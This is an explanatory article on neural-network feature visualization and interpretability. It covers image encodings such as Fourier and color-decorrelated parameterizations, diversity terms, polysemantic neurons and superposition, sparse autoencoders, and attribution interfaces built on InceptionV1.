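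Recent papers have kept most of the 2017 methods. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and combines total variation and random transformations with the penalty on large pixel values that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013. *VITAL* (2025) still adds total variation when it visualizes units in the middle layers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) and *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) optimize the image's frequencies instead of its pixels. The latter also adds random noise to every pixel and reduces it to zero over 2,048 steps. Large shapes form first because they withstand the noise, and fine details can form only later.

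Learned priors have changed more. *DEXTER* (2025) replaces the generator with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and searches for a prompt whose image activates the chosen unit. For classes, it maximizes the log probability, an objective that gave the Google researchers disappointing results without such a prior. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside bias and that a prompt inevitably loses information about the image.

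In the most detailed recent comparison, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualized features inside Stable Diffusion. They kept small random shifts, rotations of 5 degrees and scaling by a factor of 1.1, and filtered high frequencies out of the gradient. They visualized both single channels and features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activations into features that are each rarely active. Penalizing total variation helped with the channels, but they set the penalty's weight to zero for the autoencoder's features.

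When Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from random noise, the images for every channel and feature they tested collapsed into high-frequency noise. They had to start instead from an image that the model had made while they artificially strengthened the feature. For one feature, at one stage of image generation, the result was a plain picture that resembled the starting image. Early layers, by contrast, gave clear pictures even without the full set of constraints. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute this to the gradient's shorter path through the network, which fits the evidence about strides and pooling.

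Their results also show that activation is not a reliable way to judge a picture. One channel reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation, but the picture was a jumble of eyes, paws, feathers and fur. Nguyen and colleagues had likewise found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable the image was. Both groups chose their settings by looking at the pictures.

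The choice of constraints can change the conclusion about a feature. One of the autoencoder's features produced a muddy texture resembling a crowd under weak constraints and cables under stronger transformations. Szokalski and Modrzejewski needed dataset examples to decide which optimized picture to trust. They preferred the cables because the real images that activated the feature contained a similar structure.

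## How does the way an image is encoded change the result?

Two programs can pursue the same objective under the same constraints and still draw different pictures if they adjust different kinds of numbers. Researchers call the numbers that the optimizer adjusts the image parameterization, or encoding. They can be pixel colors, the strengths of waves, the weights of a small neural network or the paint on a three-dimensional model. The program only needs to be able to compute how each number affects the pixels, so that backpropagation can continue past the image. The contribution statement in *Feature Visualization* describes the section on this subject as probably the biggest technical contribution of the work.

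### The same objective by another path

Let f(x) be the objective for an image x, and let g be its gradient with respect to the pixels. Plain gradient ascent with step size η adds ηg to the image. Suppose the program instead adjusts a list of numbers, z, which a fixed matrix A turns into pixels, so x = Az. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. The program adds ηAᵀg to z, which changes the image by ηAAᵀg.

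Suppose each image x is written as Az, where z is its code, and let g be the gradient of the objective f with respect to x. If A is invertible, every image still has a code and gets the same score as before. The gradient with respect to the code is Aᵀg, which is zero only where g is zero, so the peaks are the same images. A small step along this gradient still goes uphill, since f rises at a rate of gᵀAAᵀg, the squared length of Aᵀg. But the step changes the image in a different direction, so if f has many peaks, the optimization can end at a different one. Mathematicians call this preconditioning.

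If two neighboring pixels have a gradient of (3, 1), plain ascent with a step size of 0.1 raises them by 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the pixels are instead encoded as s + 0.1d and s − 0.1d, where s is their shared brightness and d sets the difference between them. The gradient is then 3 + 1 = 4 for s and 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2 for d, so s rises by 0.4 and d by 0.02, which raises the pixels by 0.402 and 0.398. They can still take any pair of values, but they now move almost together, and a contrast between them builds up only if the gradient keeps pointing toward it over many steps.

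This explains what happens when a program blurs the gradient instead of the image, a technique several researchers had already used. Blurring multiplies the gradient g by a matrix that shrinks fine patterns. As long as the blur removes no pattern completely, that matrix can be written as AAᵀ, so the program is climbing the same objective with the image encoded differently. Mordvintsev had found that evening out the frequencies in the gradient radically changed the pictures, and Olah recognized this as gradient ascent in a different set of coordinates.

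### Waves instead of pixels

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suggest starting with an encoding whose numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable across real images. Pixel values are strongly correlated because neighboring pixels usually have similar colors. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. The strengths of these waves are uncorrelated, though not equally variable, if the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position and not on where they are in the image.

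In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so the program stores a number z for each wave and divides it by the frequency f to get the wave's strength, a = z/f. Under plain gradient ascent, only this division changes the result. If A is the matrix that converts the stored numbers to pixels, the Fourier transform by itself only rotates the coordinates, which makes AAᵀ a multiple of the identity matrix and leaves the path unchanged.

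Suppose the objective rises at the same rate G with the strength of two waves, one with 1 cycle per image and one with 100. Each wave's strength is its parameter z divided by its frequency f, so the gradient with respect to z is G/f. A step with learning rate η changes z by ηG/f, and therefore changes the strength by ηG/f². The coarse wave grows by ηG per step and the fine one by ηG/10,000.

The Google researchers used Adam instead of plain ascent. Adam divides each number's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, so when the gradients keep their signs, both values of z move by about η per step, however much the gradients differ in size. Converting z into a strength still divides by f, so the fine wave grows about 100 times more slowly than the coarse one instead of 10,000 times.

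Adam would have a much worse effect on raw pixels. Its first step changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. This is the steepest possible step when the largest change to any single pixel is limited, and it is the kind of step that produces adversarial noise. *Feature Visualization* compares the steepest directions under different measures of distance. The direction under this limit contains more high frequencies than the ordinary gradient, while the direction for the wave encoding contains fewer.

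The encoding divides by frequency, which fails for the image's average brightness because its frequency is zero. Visual's code, from a separate library that uses the same encoding, therefore treats every frequency below one cycle per image as one cycle.

### Colors

Encoding an image as waves handles correlations between positions, but the red, green and blue values at the same position are also correlated, because a bright spot in a photograph is usually bright in all three. "Feature Visualization" measures these correlations in the training photographs and removes them with a Cholesky decomposition, which factors a covariance matrix C into LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. C records how much each color varies and how much the colors vary together. If the numbers in z are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the colors Lz have the covariance C.

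With only red and green, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between them, the decomposition gives red = z₁ and green = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. Suppose the objective increases with red and does not depend on green. Plain gradient ascent makes the pixel pure red. In the new encoding, the color changes by LLᵀg = Cg, so the pixel gains 0.8 units of green for each unit of red. The optimizer can still reach pure red, but only by lowering z₂.

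The published code differs slightly from the description. On Stack Overflow, in *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset* (2020), Alexander Chebykin noticed that the matrix stored in the code is not triangular, so it can't have come from a Cholesky decomposition, and that its name refers to another method, singular value decomposition. He multiplied the matrix by itself and recovered the covariance he had measured, apart from a constant factor. The discrepancy would make no difference under plain gradient ascent, because only the product AAᵀ affects the image. It matters a little with Adam, which sets a separate step size for each number being optimized, so the result also depends on the particular matrix used.

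The same matrix appears in Visual's code. Its first column raises red, green and blue almost equally, so it controls brightness. The second shifts color between red and blue, and the third between green and the other two. The brightness column is about four times as long as the second and more than seven times as long as the third, so a step of a given size mostly changes how light or dark the picture is. Finally, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) converts each result v into a color value between 0 and 1. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, A is strictly a matrix of rates of change that varies with the image, but the same formula holds for each small step.

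### A faster search or a hidden constraint?

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used this encoding for most of their 2017 pictures. They thought it produced much better-looking results than plain pixels, and did so sooner, but they admitted that a fair comparison was hard because settings that suit one encoding may not suit the other. They were also unsure why it helped. It may only have sped up the search, so that ordinary ascent would eventually have reached the same picture. That would explain why ordinary ascent seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. But the new encoding also seemed to reduce speckle even when they turned off every other constraint, which suggests that it led the search to different peaks.

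In practice, the two explanations seem hard to separate, because the encoding can produce any speckle but the program stops long before most of it could form. Under plain gradient ascent with equal gradients, the article's 2,560 steps would move the 100-cycle wave as far as the 1-cycle wave moves in about a quarter of one step. With Adam, they would move it as far as the 1-cycle wave moves in about 26 steps.

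Random shifts probably strengthen the effect by averaging out fine patterns in the gradient. The article reports only that combining the two techniques gave better pictures than using either alone. Its successor notebooks adopted both. Lucid uses the wave and color encodings by default, as does Lucent, a PyTorch version of the library.

### One encoding for several pictures

In July 2018 Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah published *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* in Distill, which treats the wave encoding as one case of a much more general technique. Some of the encodings it covers, like the waves, can produce any image and change only which peak the search is likely to reach. Others can produce only some images, or describe an object other than a flat picture.

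Animations that blend one channel into another needed an encoding of the first kind. To show how two channels interact, the program makes a series of pictures, giving the first channel less weight and the second more from frame to frame. But each frame starts from different random noise, so an eye may be at the top left in one frame and at the bottom right in the next. These differences in layout hide the gradual change between the channels.

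Olah's solution was to compute frame i as σ(Uᵢ + S), where σ is the sigmoid, Uᵢ belongs to that frame and S is shared by all frames. S usually has a lower resolution, so it sets the rough layout and Uᵢ supplies the details. One of the Lucid notebooks shows that if the frames share everything, they come out identical.

The article explains the effect with a toy problem. Two variables, x and y, must each minimize (z² − 1)², which is lowest at z = 1 and z = −1, so they can end at the same value or at opposite ones. If x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1, gradient descent moves x up to 1 and y down to −1. The result changes when the variables are written as x = s + u and y = s + v, where s is shared. Both variables contribute to the gradient for s, so x's slope also affects y. At the start, the slope is −1.5 for x and about 0.4 for y. On its own, y would fall at a rate of 0.4. With the shared part,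 it rises at a rate of 1.5 − 2 × 0.4, or about 0.7, crosses zero and joins x at 1. Opposite values are still equally good solutions, but fewer starting points lead to them.

The objective for the published animation also includes a term that penalizes differences between neighboring frames, so the animation does not show the effect of the shared encoding alone. The notebook first shows the shared encoding without this term. The frames are then much better aligned than before, though not perfectly, and one yellow swirl turns into an eye over the series. The notebook describes the extra term as a mostly aesthetic experiment, because with it the program no longer optimizes each frame for the two channels alone.

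### Style transfer without VGG

Style transfer redraws one image, such as a photograph of Big Ben, in the style of another, such as Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The program optimizes a third image so that its activations in a chosen layer resemble the photograph's at the same positions, and its Gram matrices resemble the painting's. A Gram matrix's entry for channels i and j is the product of their activations, summed over all positions, so it records which channels tend to be active together but not where.

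By 2018 almost everybody used a classifier called VGG for style transfer, because attempts with other networks consistently looked poor. Some suggested that VGG, because it is so large, keeps information that other networks discard, or that other networks shrink the grid too aggressively. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* adds a third possible cause, the checkerboard patterns that strides and pooling leave in the gradient. If these patterns were part of the problem, a better image encoding might fix it without any change to the network.

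Mordvintsev tested style transfer on InceptionV1 with the same objective as before, but encoded the optimized image as scaled waves instead of pixels, and got a convincing painting of Big Ben. With plain pixels, the result in the accompanying Lucid notebook still mixes the two sources but is visibly worse, even with the random transformations left on. InceptionV1 evidently keeps enough information for style transfer, and the earlier failures came at least partly from the optimization process. The experiment doesn't explain why style transfer works so well with VGG and ordinary pixels, and the evidence is a handful of pictures that the researchers judged by eye.

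### Images from a small network

A compositional pattern producing network is a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns a color. Running it at every point of a grid produces an image. Kenneth Stanley introduced these networks in 2007, and artists usually searched for interesting ones by a process resembling evolution. Mordvintsev instead backpropagated the gradient from a channel of InceptionV1 through the image to the small network's weights, and updated only those weights.

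The network in the Lucid notebook has eight hidden layers and 8,451 weights and constants, while a 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values. The network therefore cannot produce most images, and it can hardly produce random speckle. The pictures are coherent even though the notebook switches off the random transformations. The article compares their smooth, glowing shapes to light-painting, in which artists bend colored light with prisms and mirrors. Each weight affects the whole picture, so broad shapes appear first and details later, and deeper networks give finer details.

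The small network assigns a color to every point, not just to the pixels in the grid, so the notebook can optimize a picture at 224 pixels and redraw it at 800. The larger version looks sharp, but InceptionV1 never processed it, so the additional detail is the small network's interpolation. Gradually blending the weights of two networks turns one picture into another.

For anyone who wants to know what a channel detects, the drawback resembles that of a learned prior. Smooth glowing bands appear in the pictures of every channel, so a band in one picture is weak evidence that the channel responds to bands. Artists may want this effect, and some later work chose encodings for their look. *Neural Painters* (2019) trains a network to imitate the brushstrokes of a painting program, then optimizes the strokes to draw "ideal" paintings of ImageNet classes. In *Rethinking Style Transfer* (2021),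 Kotovenko, Wright and colleagues apply the idea to style transfer, arguing that pixels are an unnatural choice because paintings consist of brushstrokes.

### Transparent pictures

A neuron at one position responds to a limited patch of the image, and some parts of that patch matter much more than others. An ordinary feature visualization fills the whole patch with color, so it doesn't show which parts matter. This is less of a problem for a whole channel, whose pattern fills the picture. Mordvintsev proposed making the unimportant parts transparent.

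Each pixel gets a fourth number, its opacity a, between 0 and 1. InceptionV1 accepts only three numbers per pixel, so the program lays the picture over a background and gives the network a × picture + (1 − a) × background. If the background were always black, a transparent region would look the same as a black one. The program therefore draws a new random background at every step. Making a region transparent then noticeably weakens the neuron's response unless the neuron responds well whatever appears there.

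Without a penalty on opacity, the program would make the picture fully opaque to control every pixel. To prevent this, the article multiplies the original objective by 1 minus the average opacity. A fully opaque picture that activates the neuron at 10 scores 10 × (1 − 1) = 0, while one with an average opacity of 0.3 that activates it at 8 scores 8 × (1 − 0.3) = 5.6. The program mostly reduces opacity when the picture is nearly opaque and mostly raises the activation when it is nearly transparent.

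The choice of background mattered little. Random noise worked as well as real photographs, and another Lucid notebook tried backgrounds optimized to increase or decrease the neuron's activation. The researchers had expected backgrounds that decreased it to show more precisely which parts needed to be opaque. These did no better than random noise, and they seemed to make areas around the object opaque as well, shielding it from the background. The notebook describes this as "in a sense" a null result.

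That notebook also replaces the multiplication with a heavy penalty for any average opacity other than 25 percent. The two versions show that the edge of the opaque region depends partly on how strongly the program rewards transparency. With a target of 50 percent, more of the picture would presumably remain visible. The method can indicate which parts of a pattern matter most to a neuron, but the neuron alone does not determine where the boundary falls.

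### Textures on 3D models

Computer graphics programs store a solid object as a mesh of triangles and its surface colors as a flat image, called the texture. A map assigns each corner of a triangle to a point in the texture. The map cuts the surface into patches, so a flat image optimized for a channel and pasted onto the object has visible seams, and its patterns change size and direction from one patch to the next.

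*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* optimizes the texture of a 3D object while keeping its shape fixed. At every step, the program renders the object from a random angle, passes the rendering through InceptionV1 and computes the gradient for its pixels. The program tracks which point of the texture colored each pixel, so it can pass the gradient on to the texture, which it stores as scaled waves. Two pixels on either side of a seam are neighbors in the rendering, so the pattern continues across the seam even if they lie far apart in the texture. Patches that no rendering shows keep their initial noise.

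The same procedure can transfer a style to an object. The program renders each view twice, once with the original texture, which supplies the content, and once with the new texture, which it optimizes. It compares the style painting with a running average of the Gram matrices from recent views, because matching each view separately would force every view to contain all the elements of the style, such as the stars in *The Starry Night*. In the Lucid notebook, each new view counts for 5 percent of the average, so the average covers roughly the last 20 views. Averaging also saves memory, because the program doesn't have to render many views at once, and a single consumer graphics card can handle textures of more than 10 million pixels. On a model of a rabbit, the eyes became star-like swirls in Van Gogh's style and abstract patterns in Kandinsky's, but they stayed in the right place.

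These textures are mainly useful to artists and game designers, and the authors 3D-printed one of them. They suggested that the positions of the mesh's vertices could also be optimized. Liu, Tao and Jacobson's *PAPARAZZI* (2018) did this the same year for ordinary image filters, by applying a filter to many renderings of an object and carrying the changes back to its shape.

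## Does one neuron stand for one thing?

Regardless of how the program encodes an image, it produces one picture that strongly activates a channel, and the channel may respond just as strongly to other things. The program starts from noise and climbs toward a nearby peak in activation, so for a channel that detects both golf balls and soccer balls, it could produce a picture of golf balls alone, with no sign of the soccer balls. Searching the dataset for photographs has the advantage of turning up many different images that activate a channel, some strongly and some moderately, whereas optimization usually yields a single extreme example.

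Two groups had already tried to get several images out of one unit. Wei and three colleagues sorted a network's activations over the whole training set into clusters and optimized an image for the center of each. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), started the optimization from different kinds of photograph, so that each might lead to a different peak in the unit's activation. For some units in the late layers the starting photograph made no difference, and one of them always produced the same cross between a yellow dog and a bathtub.

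### The diversity term

Mordvintsev's solution was to optimize several pictures at once and add a term to the objective that rises as the pictures become less alike. *Feature Visualization* gives a version that Olah refined. It compares the pictures by their Gram matrices, the same records of which channels are active together that style transfer uses:

G(i, j) = Σ h(x, y, i) · h(x, y, j)

The program writes each matrix out as one long list, vec(G), and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of lists. The cosine similarity is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if they have no entries in common. For pictures a and b, the diversity term is

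C = − Σₐ Σ_b≠a vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

The program maximizes C together with the channel's activation. Suppose the layer has only two channels, for fur and eyes, and each of two pictures activates it at a single position. The first picture activates fur at 2 and eyes at 1, so its matrix has the entries 4, 2, 2 and 1. The second activates only fur, also at 2, so its entries are 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their cosine similarity is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8, and since the sum counts the pair twice, C is −1.6. If both pictures had eyes, C would be −2. Leaving the eyes out of one picture therefore raises C by 0.4. If C and the activation are weighted equally, the program will leave them out as long as the channel's activation falls by less than 0.4.

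Gram matrices do not record position, and cosine similarity does not depend on overall strength, so moving a dog's head to the other side of the picture or drawing it more faintly barely improves the program's score.

The diversity term changed how the researchers interpreted channel 143 in mixed4a. The ordinary picture shows two eyes and only downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some pictures have no eyes and one has edges that curve upward, so the channel seems to detect mostly the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resemble dog fur. For channel 9 in mixed5a, the diversity term produced pictures of several kinds of ball.

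Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they did not understand the benefits of different diversity terms well. These terms push the pictures to differ from one another, which can add unrelated things to a picture, such as eyes, or separate the pictures in unnatural ways. Somebody studying the ball channel might want soccer balls in one picture and tennis balls in another, but nothing in the method favors that division. Clustering real photographs gives more natural groups, though it may reveal less about how the network behaves on other data.

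Because of the first defect, a feature's absence from a picture is safer evidence than its presence. A picture that strongly activates channel 143 without eyes shows that the channel doesn't need eyes. But if eyes appear in one picture out of four, they may be there only because the other three lack them.

### A channel for cats and cars

With the diversity term, the pictures for channel 55 in mixed4e showed cats and foxes but also the bodies of cars. More than two years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that the channel responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They denied that it detects some subtle property that cats and cars share, because the pictures contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Any resemblance between headlights and eyes wouldn't explain the legs.

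Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. The ball channel is not polysemantic, and neither is a channel that responds to dogs' heads facing either way, because one idea covers all the cases. Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to interpret. If channel 55 raises the score for "tabby cat", nobody can tell from its activation alone whether the photograph contained a cat or a car. Connections between layers are harder still to interpret. Olah and his co-authors pointed out in 2020 that if two neurons have five meanings each, a single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

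### From neurons to directions

The 2017 article took channel 55 as a sign that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units", and then considered combinations of them. An activation vector in mixed4c has 512 numbers, one per channel, so it is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a list of 512 weights, d. The component of an activation vector v along d is Σ d(z) · v(z), where z runs over the channels. A single channel is the direction with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for the rest. The program can maximize any other direction in the same way.

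Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried the simplest case by adding two channels. One responds to black-and-white images and the other to mosaics, and the picture for their sum is a black-and-white mosaic. The two patterns did not have to merge, because the sum covers all positions, so the left half of the picture could have activated one channel and the right half the other. Optimizing pairs of channels jointly therefore gives some idea of how they interact, as do the animations that blend one channel into another. But a real photograph activates hundreds of channels together, and the researchers wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". The interfaces that Google published the next year use matrix factorization to group the channels for a single photograph.

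### Are random directions just as meaningful?

If channels have no special status, a direction chosen at random should be as easy to interpret as a single channel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that it is. They took a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, and searched images outside the training set for those that most strongly activated one unit, then for those whose activations had the largest component along a random direction. In both cases, the top images for each unit or direction seemed to share a property, such as a round stroke at the top of a digit. They inferred that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

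But they judged the rows by eye and reported no counts. Some resemblance is to be expected anyway, because images far along the same direction probably have similar activation vectors.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) counted the channels that detect a recognizable concept, rather than relying on impressions. The team assembled images labeled for 1,197 visual concepts, from colors to objects, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, they marked the regions where its activation was in its own top 0.5 percent and compared these with the regions labeled for a concept. The score is the area the two sets of regions share divided by the total area they cover. A channel counted as a detector for the concept if its score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, partly because the channel's regions are so small. If a concept covers 5 percent of the pixels and the channel's 0.5 percent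 lies entirely inside it, the score is still only 0.1.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, making each new axis a random mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network classifies every image as before. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, reports a significant drop in both networks tested.

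Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert said their experience was consistent with both groups' findings. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than single channels. They gave no figures, and they hand-picked the random directions they displayed. The count by Bau and his co-authors is by far the strongest evidence of the three, though it covers only the concepts on their list. It also compares single channels only with random mixtures, so it doesn't show that single channels are the best directions to study.

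Channels might be special because the step that replaces negative values with zero acts on each channel separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this encourages the features a network detects to line up with its channels. Without such a step, a researcher could rotate the activations, reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights and get the same outputs from a network with different axes.

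### More features than neurons

Channel 55 shows that something works against that incentive. InceptionV1 has a channel in mixed4c that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found no such channel in the next layer. The weights spread the car signal over several channels that mostly detect other things, particularly dogs, so the network mixes features it had already separated. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suspected that it saves neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

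Elhage and his co-authors, including Olah, who was by then at the AI company Anthropic, built a tiny network in which they could watch this happen. Its input x is a list of made-up features, each usually zero. The network compresses x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and reconstructs it as x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b). Training minimizes the squared reconstruction errors, weighted by each feature's importance. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature.

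With five features and two hidden neurons, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

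The pentagon works because the final step discards small errors. Suppose all five directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Before the constant b is added, the reconstruction is 1 for feature 1, cos 72° = 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. If b is −0.31, the neighbors drop to zero and feature 1 keeps a value of 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are both active, each gets only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Adding b then removes features 1 and 3 and leaves only feature 2, which was not active. When each feature is active 10 percent of the time, two or more coincide in only about 8 percent of cases, so these errors do little harm. The network can therefore store three extra features, and each hidden neuron responds to several features.

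A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for far more features. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless warned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They also lacked a firm definition of a feature. They provisionally defined it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

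Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, and the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives others. A network might store fewer features than it has neurons, but in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Some rotation would then recover every feature, which is impossible when there are more features than neurons. Directions alone may also not fully describe what a network represents. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that multiplying a layer's activations by a constant leaves their direction unchanged but can switch later neurons on or off. In InceptionV1, the essay notes, such scaling changed what the later layers detected.

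### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold more features than neurons, researchers need to find more directions than the layer has channels. They now look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations. It turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers, z = f(Wₑx + bₑ), where f sets most entries to zero, and then reconstructs x as x̂ = W_d z + b_d. Each column of W_d is a direction, and researchers hope it matches one feature. The list z is typically 16 to 64 times as long as x. At a factor of 16, the 512 channels of mixed4c would give 8,192 features.

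Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z|, where the second term favors explanations with few active features. In the pentagon, the vector for feature 1 also equals the sum of its two neighbors' vectors, each multiplied by 1.62. Both options reconstruct that vector perfectly, but the penalty is λ for feature 1 alone and 3.24λ for the neighbors, so training favors the correct answer. Researchers have applied the method to InceptionV1, though most of the work concerns language models.

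Recent evidence on how well sparse autoencoders work is mixed at best. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite results from 2025 in which the features generalized poorly to new tasks, did worse than hoped in practical uses and depended heavily on the random starting values. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, distinguishes whether people can read a feature from whether it explains what the network computes.

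Korznikov and his co-authors first tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the vectors. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The fourth design allows only a fixed number of active features per vector. When every feature was equally common, it recovered 99.9 percent of them, while the other three still found almost none.

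Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions partly fixed at random values. To score a feature, one copy of a language model described the feature from the texts that activated it most, and another copy used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best partly fixed version scored 0.87.

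The directions in that version were only partly random, however. They started at random but could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, such as the main one Korznikov and colleagues studied. When they fixed the directions completely, an autoencoder reproduced 58 percent of the variation, against 85 percent for an ordinary one. Training the directions evidently matters, even if the usual interpretability score barely reflects it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

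## How were feature visualization and attribution combined in one interface?

In early 2018 the Google group relied mainly on single channels, many of which had readable pictures, and wanted to connect those pictures to the network's decisions. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors argued that two research communities each had half of what was needed. Machine learning researchers had invented feature visualization, attribution and other methods, but studied each one alone and displayed the results in standard forms such as saliency maps. Researchers in human-computer interaction had begun to build rich interfaces for neural networks but had not engaged deeply with these methods.

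In their view, the division also held back the methods, because nobody had needed to generalize or combine them. An interface creates that need, because users who can point at any part of a hidden layer will want to know what caused it. Attribution then has to work between hidden layers as well as between the output and the input. The article argues this with a series of working interfaces, most of which add one method to the previous interface.

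### A dictionary of pictures

Johnson and Olah coined the term "semantic dictionary" for the simplest interface. The user points at a spot in a photograph. The program takes the activation vector at that position, sorts the channels from most to least active, and shows each channel's feature visualization in place of its number. Google's announcement shows a photograph of a puppy and a kitten beside four of these pictures. A channel's picture is the same for every photograph, so researchers can make the pictures in advance and the program only has to look them up.

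Words would take up less space than pictures, but the researchers thought words would lose too much information. InceptionV1 has several channels for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how long or droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them. The label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Some patterns are familiar but have no convenient name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network might also learn something for which people have no concept.

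The dictionary works only if one picture can represent everything a channel responds to. Channel 55 of mixed4e responds to both cats and cars, so it could appear as a cat when the photograph contains a car. The order of the entries can also mislead, because the most active channel comes first even though it may have little effect on the network's choice of label.

### A picture for every position

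A semantic dictionary describes one position at a time. To show the whole photograph at once, the program optimizes a picture for each position, using that position's activation vector as the direction to maximize. DeepDream also weights each channel by its activation, but here the weights come from the photograph and stay fixed. In mixed4d this produces 196 small pictures, which the program arranges in the same 14 × 14 grid as the positions. For the puppy and the kitten, the grids show simple combinations of edges in early layers, then textures, and later ears, snouts, heads and legs.

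*Activation Grids*, a notebook that accompanies the article, shows what goes wrong when the program optimizes every picture independently. Two neighboring positions may both contain a dog's snout, but one picture shows it facing left and the other facing right. The notebook applies the remedy that the group also used for animations, a partly shared encoding. It first finds six groups of channels that tend to be active together and optimizes one shared picture for each group. Before the conversion to colors, the picture for position i is

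0.7 × Uᵢ + 0.5 × Σ g(i, j) · Sⱼ

where Uᵢ belongs to that position alone, Sⱼ is the shared picture for group j, and g(i, j) is the strength of group j at that position. Positions with similar activations therefore tend to get similar pictures, although each can still become any image. To save memory, the program updates only 64 randomly chosen pictures per step. The grids are easier to read as a result, but some of the smooth transitions between neighbors come from the shared encoding and not from the network.

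Optimization uses only the direction of an activation vector, so a position that barely responds gets as vivid a picture as one that responds strongly. The researchers corrected this by making the area of each picture proportional to the length of its vector. Google called the technique "almost a kind of MRI for neural networks". The comparison suits the grid quite well, since both the grid and a brain scan show where activity is strong but not what it causes.

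### Attribution by position

To estimate what each position caused, the program uses the linear formula for attribution, activation times gradient. A position contains one neuron per channel, so its attribution to a class with logit S is the sum over channels z:

A(x, y) = Σ h(x, y, z) · ∂S/∂h(x, y, z)

This is the dot product of the activation vector and the gradient at that position. The same sum works for any other set of neurons.

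An ordinary saliency map applies attribution to pixels, which Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors considered the wrong unit. A pixel means little apart from its neighbors, and its value changes with the brightness of the photograph. Asking whether the floppy ear at a position mattered is more useful than asking whether the color of one pixel did. Class activation mapping, an earlier family of methods, already computed attribution in a hidden layer, but it displayed the result on the photograph, so users could see where the evidence was without seeing what the network had detected there.

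For attribution by position, the researchers changed how gradients pass through max pooling. Suppose a pooling step covers four positions with activations of 5, 4.9, 0.1 and 0. Ordinary backpropagation credits only the 5, although the 4.9 is nearly equal and a slight change in the photograph could reverse their order. The researchers instead divided the gradient in proportion to the activations, so the four positions get 50, 49, 1 and 0 percent. They also canceled the checkerboard pattern that strides leave in the gradient. These changes make the maps smoother, but the maps no longer show the network's exact gradient. For example, a small increase in the 4.9 would not change the pooling output, yet that position gets almost half of the credit.

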